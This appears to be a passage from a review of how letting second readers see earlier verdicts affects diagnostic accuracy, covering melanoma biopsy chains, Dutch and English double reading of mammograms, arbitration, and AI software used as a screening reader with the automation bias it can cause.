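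*Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) gives some support to letting the second reader see the first diagnosis. The study used 100 biopsies, twenty from each of five diagnostic classes, and counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the class agreed by three experts. Single readers were right 65.3% of the time. Combining three blind readings raised this to 69.2%, using the majority diagnosis or, when all three differed, the middle class. A chain of three readers, in which the second saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both, reached 69.9%.

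The blind readings came from one study and the readings with earlier diagnoses visible came from another, so nobody randomised readers between the two designs. The confidence intervals are also too wide to rule out a difference of two or three percentage points. But if seeing earlier diagnoses made the final diagnosis much less accurate, the effect should have shown up in these cases, which were harder than those in ordinary practice.

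### How sensible followers mislead the system

A second checker can give the answer most likely to be right every time and still catch no errors. Suppose the first checker is right on 80 cases in 100 and the second, working alone, on 70, and that they err independently on a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. When their judgements differ, the first is more likely to be right. A second checker who sees the first answer and cares only about being right should therefore always copy it. This raises the second checker's correct answers from 70 to 80 but catches none of the first checker's 20 errors. A blind second checker would dispute 14 of those errors, but also 24 correct answers, and someone would then have to settle the disputes.

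In a longer chain, the same reasoning produces what economists call an information cascade. Suppose each checker is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and keeps their own answer when the odds are even. The first checker reports the answer her evidence supports. The second does too, because if his evidence conflicts with her verdict, the two cancel out. If the first two agree, the third should join them even when his evidence points the other way, because two opinions outweigh one. Nobody can then infer from his verdict what he saw.

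| Out of 1,000 cases | Three blind checkers | Three who see earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 784 | 784 |
| All three agree | 370 | 580 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 27 | 90 |

With three checkers, the majority is right equally often in both designs, because the third answer matters only when the first two disagree, and the third checker then uses his own evidence. But unanimous answers are wrong 16% of the time in the visible chain and 7% of the time among blind checkers. Longer visible chains are also less accurate than blind checks. With nine checkers, the majority would be right about 90% of the time if they were blind and 84% of the time in a visible chain. Adding more checkers to the chain hardly helps, because once one answer leads by two, everyone afterwards copies it.

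Kerr and colleagues found much the same pattern in their three-reader chains. Accuracy hardly differed, but all three readers chose the same class in 59.8% of visible chains and 49.9% of blind sets. When the combined diagnosis was wrong, the three were unanimous in 29.9% of visible chains and 19.0% of blind sets. Real readers have more information than a bare yes or no, and one who is sure enough can disagree with the earlier answers, so people follow less mechanically than the cascade model predicts.

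Experts classified one of the biopsies as a class V melanoma. Seven of the sixteen visible chains that read it arrived at class III or lower. In two of those seven, all three readers chose class III, which covers severe atypia and melanoma that has not yet invaded. Across the study, third readers felt about half a point more confident on a six-point scale when their diagnosis matched both earlier ones. That extra confidence would be reasonable if the three had judged separately.

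## Breast screening with two human readers

Radiologists often list alliterative error, in which one reader repeats another's mistake, as a source of error, but Cooper and colleagues found few studies of it. The largest comparisons come from screening programmes in the Netherlands and England. Dutch radiologists who could see the first reader's decision seem to have repeated that reader's misses, while English radiologists who could see it repeated the first reader's alarms.

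### A Dutch region that switched every month

*Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) covers 87,487 digital mammograms that pairs of radiologists read in the south of the Netherlands between July 2009 and July 2011. The second radiologist could see the first decision in alternate months, so 44,491 examinations were read blind and 42,996 with the first decision visible. The programme had no arbitration, so a woman went for further tests if either radiologist wanted her to. The researchers then traced interval cancers for two years.

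| | Blind second reader | Second reader sees first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False alarms, as a share of all women | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% |

Blind reading produced statistically significant increases in recalls, false alarms and sensitivity compared with visible reading, but the difference in cancers found was not significant (p = 0.14). This can happen because the number of cancers found depends partly on how many women in each group happened to have cancer. Sensitivity accounts for this by measuring the share of cancers found, which was 83% (7.4 / (7.4 + 1.5)) with blind reading and 76% (6.5 / (6.5 + 2.1)) with visible reading.

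Per 1,000 women, blind reading produced 4.4 more recalls and found 0.9 more cancers. About one in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same proportion as for the programme's other recalls. Interval cancers fell by 0.6 per 1,000, which is 0.3 less than the increase in cancers found. The difference could be due to chance, or blind readers may have found some slow-growing cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years.

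The extra false alarms also led to more needle biopsies. Among women who turned out not to have cancer, radiologists took 2.6 ultrasound-guided biopsies per 1,000 women screened under blind reading, compared with 1.4 under visible reading. The rates for X-ray-guided biopsies were 5.9 and 4.7.

Alternating the method by month is a strong design, though it isn't a randomised trial. Both methods ran in the same region over the same two years, so differences between hospitals or populations can't easily explain the results. But the radiologists knew which method they were using, so first readers may have read differently in months when a colleague would see their decision.

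### An English comparison between centres

Cooper and colleagues had data on about thirteen times as many women, but their design was weaker because it mostly compared one centre with another. Of the 43 English centres, 23 let the second reader see the first decision, 14 kept the second reader blind, and six did some of each. All the centres sent disagreements to arbitration.

| | Blind second reader | Second reader sees first decision |
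|---|---|---|
| First reader recalled | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader disagreed with a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Second reader recalled a woman whom the first had passed | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |

(The 1.7% figures follow from the study's counts. Sensitivity here includes interval cancers found within three years, since English women attend every three years.)

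Seeing that the first reader had recalled a woman made second readers about one-seventh less likely to dispute the decision. If the readers who could see the first decision had disputed recalls as often as blind readers did, about 2,200 more women would have gone to arbitration, or three in every 1,000 screened at their centres. Seeing that the first reader had passed a woman made no visible difference to how often second readers recalled her.

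The lower recall rate and higher positive predictive value are harder to attribute to blinding. First readers decide before there is another decision to copy, but they also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (first row of the table). The gap between the two groups of first readers was 2.6 women per 1,000, larger than the final gap of 2.0 per 1,000 after arbitration. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may change their behaviour when a colleague will see their decision, or that blind reading trains people to read better. Centres that chose blind reading may also have had more experienced readers or served different populations of women.

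This objection applies less to the difference in disputes. If first readers at the blind centres recalled fewer women, the women they did recall probably had more obvious abnormalities, so second readers should have agreed with them more often, but they agreed less often. A stricter culture at those centres might explain some of this, but stricter second readers should also have added fewer recalls of their own, and they did not.

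The researchers repeated the analysis for the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres and again found lower recall with a blind second reader. This reduces the problem of comparing centres but doesn't remove it. In the English software, the first reader selects the blind setting and the second reader can change it during the session, so readers who work blind may differ from colleagues who don't.

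### Why blinding raised recalls in one country and lowered them in the other

Blinding raised the recall rate in the Dutch programme and was associated with a lower rate in the English one because the two programmes handle disagreements differently. For example, if the first reader recalls 50 women out of 1,000, a blind second reader would dispute 20 of those recalls and add 16 women whom the first reader had not recalled.

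With arbitration, the 30 agreed recalls go ahead and a third reader decides the 36 disputed cases. If the third reader recalls a quarter of them, the total is 39. A second reader who can see the first decision might dispute only 17 of the first reader's recalls, as in the English data. Then 33 recalls go ahead without arbitration, the third reader recalls about 8 of the 33 disputed cases, and the total is 41. Copying raises the recall rate because three more women are recalled without arbitration.

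Under the Dutch rule, the programme recalls all 66 women in either case, because the first reader's 50 recalls stand whatever the second reader thinks. The second reader can change the result only by recalling women whom the first reader passed. If seeing a normal result makes her less likely to do so, and she adds 10 women instead of 16, the total drops to 60, and some of the women no longer recalled may have cancer.

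Each programme's outcomes therefore reveal only one kind of copying. Copied recalls don't change the Dutch recall rate, but they would show up clearly in English arbitration. English second readers could also have copied normal results, and it is unclear why they showed no sign of it. One possible reason is that an English second reader who recalls a woman the first reader passed as normal is only asking for a third opinion, while a Dutch second reader was sending the woman to hospital against a colleague's judgement. Neither study tested this.

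The Dutch researchers also estimated what arbitration would have done in their own programme. In an overlapping series of 84,927 examinations, they randomly assigned a third radiologist to each case where the two readers had disagreed about recall, to decide in retrospect whether to recall the woman.

| | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
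| Blind, recall if either reader wants it | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Blind, third reader settles disputes | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Visible, recall if either reader wants it | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Visible, third reader settles disputes | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% | 27.5% |

With a third reader to arbitrate, blind reading gives a slightly lower recall rate than visible reading, as in England. Blind reading with arbitration also reaches the same sensitivity as visible reading without it, while recalling about a fifth fewer women. But arbitration removed the whole gain in sensitivity from blinding. It would have spared about 12 in every 1,000 women a recall, but missed 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women that the blind pair had found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a programme weighs avoiding about 17 recalls against delaying one diagnosis. The third readers knew that no woman's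 care depended on their answers, which may have made them quicker to dismiss a finding.

Disagreements made up 830 of the 1,452 recalls when the second reading was blind, and 346 of the 1,188 when the second radiologist could see the first decision. The number of disagreements fell by nearly 60% between groups of similar size, a much bigger effect than in England. Some of this drop may not reflect real agreement, because a second Dutch radiologist who could see that the first had already recalled a woman had little reason to record a dissent that would change nothing.

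### What a second reader finds

Coolen and colleagues give the clearest count of what a blind second reading adds. They report on 99,013 Dutch mammograms from 2013 to 2015 that all had a blind second reading. The first radiologists recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second radiologists recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers.

The second reader found nearly 12% of the cancers that the radiologists detected. About 13% of the added recalls were correct, compared with 21% of the first reader's, and there were between six and seven false alarms for each added cancer. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of the second reading, because Coolen and colleagues can't be sure that the first radiologists would have read the same way without a second reader.

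In these counts, the two blind readers' misses were also far from independent. In total, 866 women had cancer, including 162 with interval cancers and six whose cancers a supervisor picked up after a mammographer's warning. The first reader found 71% of the 866 and missed 250. If the second reader had been equally good on those 250, she would have found about 178, but she found 82. Many of the others probably weren't visible when the women were screened.

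English figures are close to the Dutch ones. In *Cohort Evaluation in the CO-OPS Trial*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018) analysed a year of data on 805,206 women and attributed 627 of the 7,055 cancers found (8.9%) to the second reader alone. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, a template for hospitals auditing their own readers, gives about 10% as the expected share of cancers that one reader catches and the other misses.

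Blinding second readers doesn't seem to have changed their contribution in England. They were responsible for 8.6% of the cancers found when they were blind and 9.3% when they could see the first decision (calculated by subtraction from Cooper and colleagues' counts). Seeing the first decision may have helped them avoid disputing correct recalls. Second readers did not recall 3.8% of the cancers eventually found under blind reading, compared with 2.9% under visible reading. Arbitrators recalled all of those cases, but the counts leave out any cancers that arbitrators did not recall.

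The cancers that only the second reader finds tend to be less dangerous. In the English data, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the other cancers. The invasive cancers that only the second reader found were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm, and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes. In the Dutch data, 59% of the invasive cancers added by the second reader were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found.

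Finding small cancers early is the purpose of screening, so this could be a benefit. But some of these cancers would never have harmed the woman, and finding them, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment. Neither dataset can be used to separate these cancers from the harmful ones. In the Dutch comparison, blind reading had higher sensitivity and fewer interval cancers, which are the ones screening is meant to prevent. This is somewhat better evidence of benefit than a higher count of cancers would be.

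### Who reads first

In the Scottish study of 83,265 examinations, second readers could choose to look at the first opinion. De Vries and colleagues tested whether experience affects how often the second reader agrees with the first. They measured agreement for 81 pairs of readers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.58, but pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

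If two readers judge every case without influencing each other, they should agree about equally often whichever of them reads first. But for four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test, agreement with the same partners differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second. Pairs agreed more when the more experienced reader went first. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's lead in years of experience was −0.40.

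De Vries and colleagues found that agreement between the two readers, measured by kappa, did not correlate with the recall rate, the number of cancers found or the share of disputed cases that the third reader recalled. However, a pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the third reader than a pair with a kappa of 0.4.

This is only weak evidence that copying does no harm. The average pair read about 1,000 women's mammograms, and screening found cancer in nine of those women. Chance alone would move that number by about three either way, so if copying made a pair miss one cancer in ten, the loss would be too small to distinguish from that variation. The researchers also left out interval cancers because each pair had too few, so they could not measure sensitivity. They acknowledge that there may be harm and that less independent evaluation may mean fewer cancers found.

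One proposal is to start newly qualified readers as second readers who can see the first opinion, so that they learn from it. This makes sense as training, but it is a weaker check because the person most likely to defer has to catch the senior reader's mistakes. If the junior reader went first, the experienced reader would be more willing to dispute the decision she saw. Many English services may already do something like this, because Cooper and colleagues found that second readers outperformed first readers and thought that senior staff might read second more often. If so, the influence they measured may be smaller than it would be with juniors reading second.

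### Third readers and meetings

Of the 46 centres in the English trial, 13 settled disagreements with a single third reader and 33 with a group of two or more readers. Some also sent cases to arbitration when both readers wanted a recall, to lower a high recall rate. The NHS Breast Screening Programme strongly advises this for services whose recall rates exceed its standards. Arbitrating these cases should also limit the damage from copying, because a recall that the second reader copied from the first would still get a third opinion.

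Public Health England, then the agency in charge of screening, notes in its *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) that an arbitrator cannot increase sensitivity, only reduce unnecessary recalls. But arbitration might raise sensitivity indirectly if readers flag doubtful cases more readily when they know those cases will get another look.

The agency recommends that arbitrators read at least 5,000 films a year, have more than two years' experience in breast screening and take part in the clinics where recalled women have their tests. Clinic work teaches them which kinds of abnormality turn out to be harmless. This advice is based on expert opinion, not on trials of different arbitrators.

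An arbitrator usually isn't blind. In the Scottish service the third reader sees both earlier assessments and the images, and in a consensus meeting the readers can defend their views in person. The arbitrator can't simply copy the earlier decision, because the two readers disagree, but may still give a senior colleague's opinion more weight than the images justify. Hiding the opinions would help only partly, because the arbitrator would still know that a reader had found the case suspicious. That information is useful, since 13% of the women whom only the second Dutch radiologist recalled had cancer, compared with 0.7% of all the women screened.

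Double-reading only some cases can also reveal the first decision to the second reader. In *Improving ACRs*, the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer, which coordinates cancer policy, considers double-reading only the potential recalls to be the most realistic option for Canada, given its limited resources. A second reader who receives only those cases knows the first decision before opening the images. This check can remove false alarms but cannot find cancers the first reader missed, even if the software hides the first decision.

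Some women whom arbitrators decide not to recall have cancer. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening*, studied 183 Dutch cases in which readers disagreed and a panel made the final decision. Recalling all of these women would have raised the recall rate at repeat screenings from 0.8% to 0.9%, and the number of cancers found from 4.4 to 4.5 per 1,000 women. With recall rates that low, the panel was turning away very few women, so overruling it would have had little downside.

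A programme can also send only some disputes to a third reader. Dutch radiologists grade findings on a standard scale called BI-RADS, on which 0 means the woman needs more imaging, usually for something with a cancer risk of about 7%. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, found that having a third reader settle only disputes over these findings would have lowered the recall rate without reducing sensitivity or the number of cancers found, whether or not the second reader saw the first decision. Sending every dispute to a third reader lowered the blind pairs' sensitivity by seven points, so selective arbitration looks like the better use of a third opinion, although the evidence for it rests on decisions made in retrospect.

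An audit by Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*, gives an idea of the workload, though it covers a British clinic for women who already had symptoms. Over 18 months, a weekly meeting at the hospital in Bath discussed 395 patients, out of 2,673 mammograms. It sent 183 of them home or back to routine screening and recalled 212, of whom 51 had cancer. The meeting also took cases on which both readers agreed, so it did more than settle disputes.

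*Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) reports 36 disagreements in 4,654 mammograms in Dundee when the team was experienced, and 92 in 3,738 when it included more beginners. Four of the 36 disputed cases were cancer. Inexperienced teams thus need more arbitration, but a low number of disputes doesn't prove good reading, because readers who copy each other also rarely disagree.

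### What European and English guidance recommends

According to Cooper and colleagues, European guidance once recommended blinding the second reader. This was hard to do with film. Duijm and colleagues wrote in 2009 that full blinding would have been too complex in Dutch practice. They expected the switch to digital images to make full blinding possible and to allow each reader's score to be recorded automatically.

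The fourth edition of the *European guidelines for quality assurance in breast cancer screening and diagnosis* also set limits on recalls, which its chapter on reading treats as a harm to be kept low. At repeat screenings, programmes should recall fewer than 5% of women and preferably fewer than 3%, though rates below 1% are likely to mean missed cancers. In the Dutch programme, blind second reading without arbitration raised the recall rate from 2.8% to 3.3%. Those figures include some women attending for the first time, for whom the limits are higher, but a programme already close to its limit would have to weigh the extra recalls.

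The European Commission's newer *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) contain no such recommendation on blinding. They suggest double reading, with consensus or arbitration for disagreements, over single reading. They estimate that, per 100,000 mammograms, double reading finds 37 more cancers and results in 48 fewer interval cancers and 443 more false alarms. They report no difference in accuracy between consensus and arbitration, and mention blinding only as a way to improve future research. The review question covered double reading of any kind, "independent or dependent, blinded or not", so the pooled studies can't show which kind is better.

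De Vries and colleagues found that the European position had not changed by 2023, so national programmes decide whether to blind the second reader. The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England leaves the choice to each service. It cites the Dutch comparison as evidence that blind reading increases sensitivity but lowers specificity, meaning more false alarms among healthy women. However, the Dutch programme recalled every disputed case, while English services send disputed cases to arbitration. In the English data, sensitivity was the same with and without blinding, and false alarms were slightly less common with blinding.

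## An algorithm as one of the radiology readers

Many screening programmes are short of radiologists, so several have tried replacing some of the radiologists' readings with software. The software can finish its reading before any radiologist opens the images, so each programme has to decide whether radiologists see its result before, during or only after their own reading.

Hospitals have tried an older generation of such software, called computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious spots on the screen. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports that over 83% of American facilities adopted it. One of these systems raised recalls and lowered specificity when the NHS programme tested it as an alternative to double reading. Current systems use deep learning, so developers train them on very large sets of mammograms instead of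 programming in the features to look for.

### Three places for an algorithm

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a systematic review, groups the research by three uses of the program. The program can act as a separate reader, scoring each mammogram out of the radiologists' sight before the service compares the results. It can act as a prompt, marking suspicious areas on the screen while the radiologist makes the decision. It can also sort examinations, determining how many radiologists, if any, will read each one.

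Three large studies used these arrangements, two of them in combination. ScreenTrustCAD tested the algorithm as a separate reader in Stockholm (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). MASAI, a randomised trial in southern Sweden, combined sorting with prompts (methods in Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). PRAIM followed German services where radiologists could choose whether to use the software (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

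| | ScreenTrustCAD | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What radiologists see before reading | Nothing | A risk score from 1 to 10 | A "normal" label on about six examinations in ten |
| What they see later in their own reading | Nothing | Marks on images scoring 8 to 10, after a first look without them | An alert and a marked area, only if they enter a normal result on a highly suspicious case |
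| Whether the second radiologist sees the first one's result | No | Yes | No, if "independent" means blind here |
| Number of radiologists | Two | One for scores 1 to 9, two for score 10 | Two |

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, tested how far a wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls their study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the BI-RADS scale. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

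| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give a rough upper limit for *a*, the share of catchable errors that a checker misses because of the first answer. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 79.7% of the time without any suggestion, the wrong suggestions eliminated three-quarters of their correct answers, so *a* is 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.45 for the very experienced radiologists. The true values are probably lower, because the right suggestions must have raised the figures in the middle column.

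A later experiment on brain scans did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 scans with and without AI findings. Some of the findings were false, such as a harmless variation in vessel shape. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it, so *a* is about 0.63. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

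In both experiments, inexperienced readers were the most easily misled, but the results for experts differed. The aneurysm study had only three readers at each level, too few to show that experts are immune. Dratsch's experiment probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary screening, where most women are healthy and a reader who has seen many false alarms learns to expect them.

### A separate reader in Stockholm

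ScreenTrustCAD covered 55,581 women between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and a program read each examination, and neither radiologist saw the other's result or the program's. If any of the three found something abnormal, two radiologists held a consensus discussion, in which they first saw the program's score and the areas it had outlined.

Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to the discussion. Two radiologists found 250 cancers with 1,629 recalls. One radiologist and the program found 261 with 1,556 recalls. The program alone would have found 246 with 861 recalls, and all three readers together found 269 with 1,716.

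These comparisons are less hypothetical than a study of old images, because women had further tests as a result of the program's flags. But the panel always had three readings to consider. If a service replaced a radiologist with the program, the panel would know that only one radiologist, instead of two, had passed a woman whom the program flagged, and might be more willing to recall her. That could change both the number of extra cancers found and the size of the fall in recalls. Lunit, which makes the software, reimbursed the hospital's costs.

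The counts also show how the panel treated flags from different sources. Subtracting the results for one combination of readers from another gives this breakdown:

| Who flagged the examination | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program only | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 | 22% |
| One or both radiologists only | 2,840 | 855 (30%) | 23 | 3% |
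| The program and at least one radiologist | 1,264 | 774 (61%) | 227 | 29% |

The panel was about six times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by radiologists as one flagged only by the program. Yet recalls of women flagged only by the program were about eight times as likely to find cancer. The panel seems to have required much stronger evidence before acting on the program's flags.

Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two colleagues had already found nothing suspicious nudged panels towards a negative decision. This is anchoring on the human readings, and it happened at the consensus stage even though every first reading was blind. The radiologists at the discussion had sometimes read the images themselves, so they may have had a finding of their own to defend, while nobody had a similar stake in the program's findings.

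The panel may have been right to be sceptical. Two clear readings by experienced radiologists are evidence that a woman is healthy, and the cases that only the program flagged did include many false alarms. The number of cancers among the 1,811 women the panel sent home is missing, though the researchers planned a follow-up at 23 months to look for interval cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the trial raised concerns that radiologists agree too readily with the program's wrong flags and too rarely with its correct ones.

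A service could limit the problem by hiding whether a colleague or the program raised each flag, an approach ScreenTrustCAD did not try. The panel would still see the marked area but could not apply a different standard to each source.

### Using the influence on purpose

MASAI's researchers showed radiologists the program's risk score instead of hiding it. Lång and colleagues wrote that they meant to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to be less inclined to recall a woman they knew was at low risk and more inclined to recall one they knew was at high risk. In signal detection terms, the risk score shifts the radiologist's criterion. The researchers also told radiologists to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

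There is a good argument for showing readers the algorithm's scores. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, screening found cancer in 72 per 1,000 of those with a score of 10 and in 0.2 per 1,000 of those with scores from 1 to 7. A reader who ignored a difference that large would be discarding evidence. But these readers could see the scores. If a low score made them search less carefully, they would find fewer cancers among low-scoring women, and the scores would look more accurate than they are. Correcting for this requires counting the cancers that are found later.

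The final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, do include those cancers. They cover 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

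| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI-supported reading and 93 with standard reading, and a 44% reduction in reading work with AI support. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading would produce at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. It succeeded, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The 12% drop in interval cancers could easily be due to chance.

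The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but not all of it reflects cancers caught in time. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 detected at screening and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If AI had added the 1.4 without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% (6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76)). Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others may be overdiagnosed. In AI's favour, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones, and the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48).

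Lång and colleagues concluded from the interim results that seeing the scores and marks did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The equal rates are weak evidence for this. Single reading tends to produce fewer false alarms than double reading, while the marks and the instruction to recall the highest scores tend to produce more, so these effects could cancel out.

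The radiologists often overruled the program, which is a better sign that they were not just copying its verdicts. It placed 490 women in the highest 1%, and the instructions told the readers to recall all of them except the obvious false alarms. The readers recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301. However, these readers were experienced (14 of the 16 had more than five years' practice in breast imaging), and they knew they were in a trial.

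MASAI also had no blind comparison group. In both groups the second radiologist could see the first's decision, because that is normal practice in the region. The trial therefore compares radiologists influenced by a program with radiologists influenced by a colleague. Blind double reading raised sensitivity by about seven points in the Dutch programme described earlier, roughly as much as AI did in MASAI. The programmes differ too much for a direct comparison, but a blind control group might have narrowed the difference in sensitivity between MASAI's two groups.

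### An alert after the radiologist's own answer

The software in PRAIM, made by the German company Vara, labeled some examinations normal, and radiologists saw this label in their list of cases before they opened the images. When the software classified an examination as suspicious for cancer, it hid this unless a radiologist entered a normal result. It then showed an alert that marked the area and prompted a second look. Only the alert is therefore a form of commit-then-reveal.

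Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software. The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the other group, and the recall rates were about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). Most of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ.

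Radiologists chose their software for each examination, and the women were not randomised. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer for the examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. This put more cancers into the control group, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for it by weighting. Before the correction, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), and a smaller share of those recalls were cancers (14.5% against 15.6%). After the correction, the AI group did better on both measures. Several checks supported the correction, including one with a dummy intervention that showed almost no effect, as expected. Still, a favourable result that appears only after weighting is less convincing than one from a randomised trial, and Vara staff were among the researchers.

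The records of what happened after each alert don't need this adjustment. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their answer after 1,077 of them (48%). The consensus conference then recalled 541 of those women, and 204 of the women recalled (38%) had cancer. The other radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far in saying that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. The 1,156 rejected alerts may also include cancers, and the researchers expect to need two or three years of follow-up to find out.

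The "normal" label may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. In the AI group, radiologists and the consensus conference found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the program considered normal. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36, so 16 may have been missed. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the two groups had a different mix of readers. Some control readers may also have noticed the label before they switched software.

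Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, compared with 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. Normal images are quicker to read, so the shorter time doesn't prove that radiologists looked less carefully. There is no sign in the raw counts that the label reduced needless recalls, which Eisemann and colleagues thought it might do by exploiting automation bias. Readers recalled 1.2% of the women with the label in the AI group and 1.1% of those in the control group. Even if the label caused readers to miss 16 cancers, the alerts helped them find far more.

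### Separating what the program knows from what readers see

Good results with visible AI output show that the whole arrangement works at least as well as the one it replaced, but they don't rule out anchoring, because an accurate program can help radiologists more than its influence hurts. Suppose 100 women have cancer and a program marks 85 of them. A radiologist working alone finds 70 of the cancers, including 61 of the 85 marked ones and 9 of the 15 unmarked ones. When she can see the marks, she finds 80, including 75 of the marked cancers but only 5 of the unmarked ones, because she searches less carefully where there are no marks.

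In a trial, the radiologist would find 80 cancers with the program instead of 70 without it, so the program would be a success. But these totals would not show that she missed four cancers she would have found on her own. If she read the images before seeing the program's marks, she might find 84.

To measure this loss, researchers would have to run the same program, with the same threshold, on every woman's images and randomly decide whether her radiologists see the output. They could then compare how often radiologists found the cancers that the program missed, with and without its output on the screen. The same comparison for the program's false alarms would show how many of these radiologists accepted only because they saw the output. A third group, in which radiologists recorded their own answer before seeing the output, would show how much of the loss a change in timing could recover.

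MASAI can't provide this comparison yet, because nobody ran the program on the control group's images during the trial. The researchers are storing the images, so a later analysis could identify what the program would have flagged. That analysis still couldn't separate the effects of visibility from those of single reading and the recall instruction. PRAIM came closer because its program scored every woman's examination but showed the result only to some radiologists. In the control group, 3,140 examinations crossed the threshold for an alert, although the software would have shown one only if a radiologist had entered a normal result. If the software had assigned the viewer at random, the study would have directly measured the effect of showing an alert.

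Such a trial would need about 200,000 women in each group, nearly four times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one-fifth in interval cancers from the rate in MASAI's control group. Reader studies are cheaper because researchers can choose images with known outcomes. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read and discussed old mammograms without AI, then did so again with AI six weeks later. Half of the women in the images had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Readers who expect so much cancer may respond to a mark quite differently.

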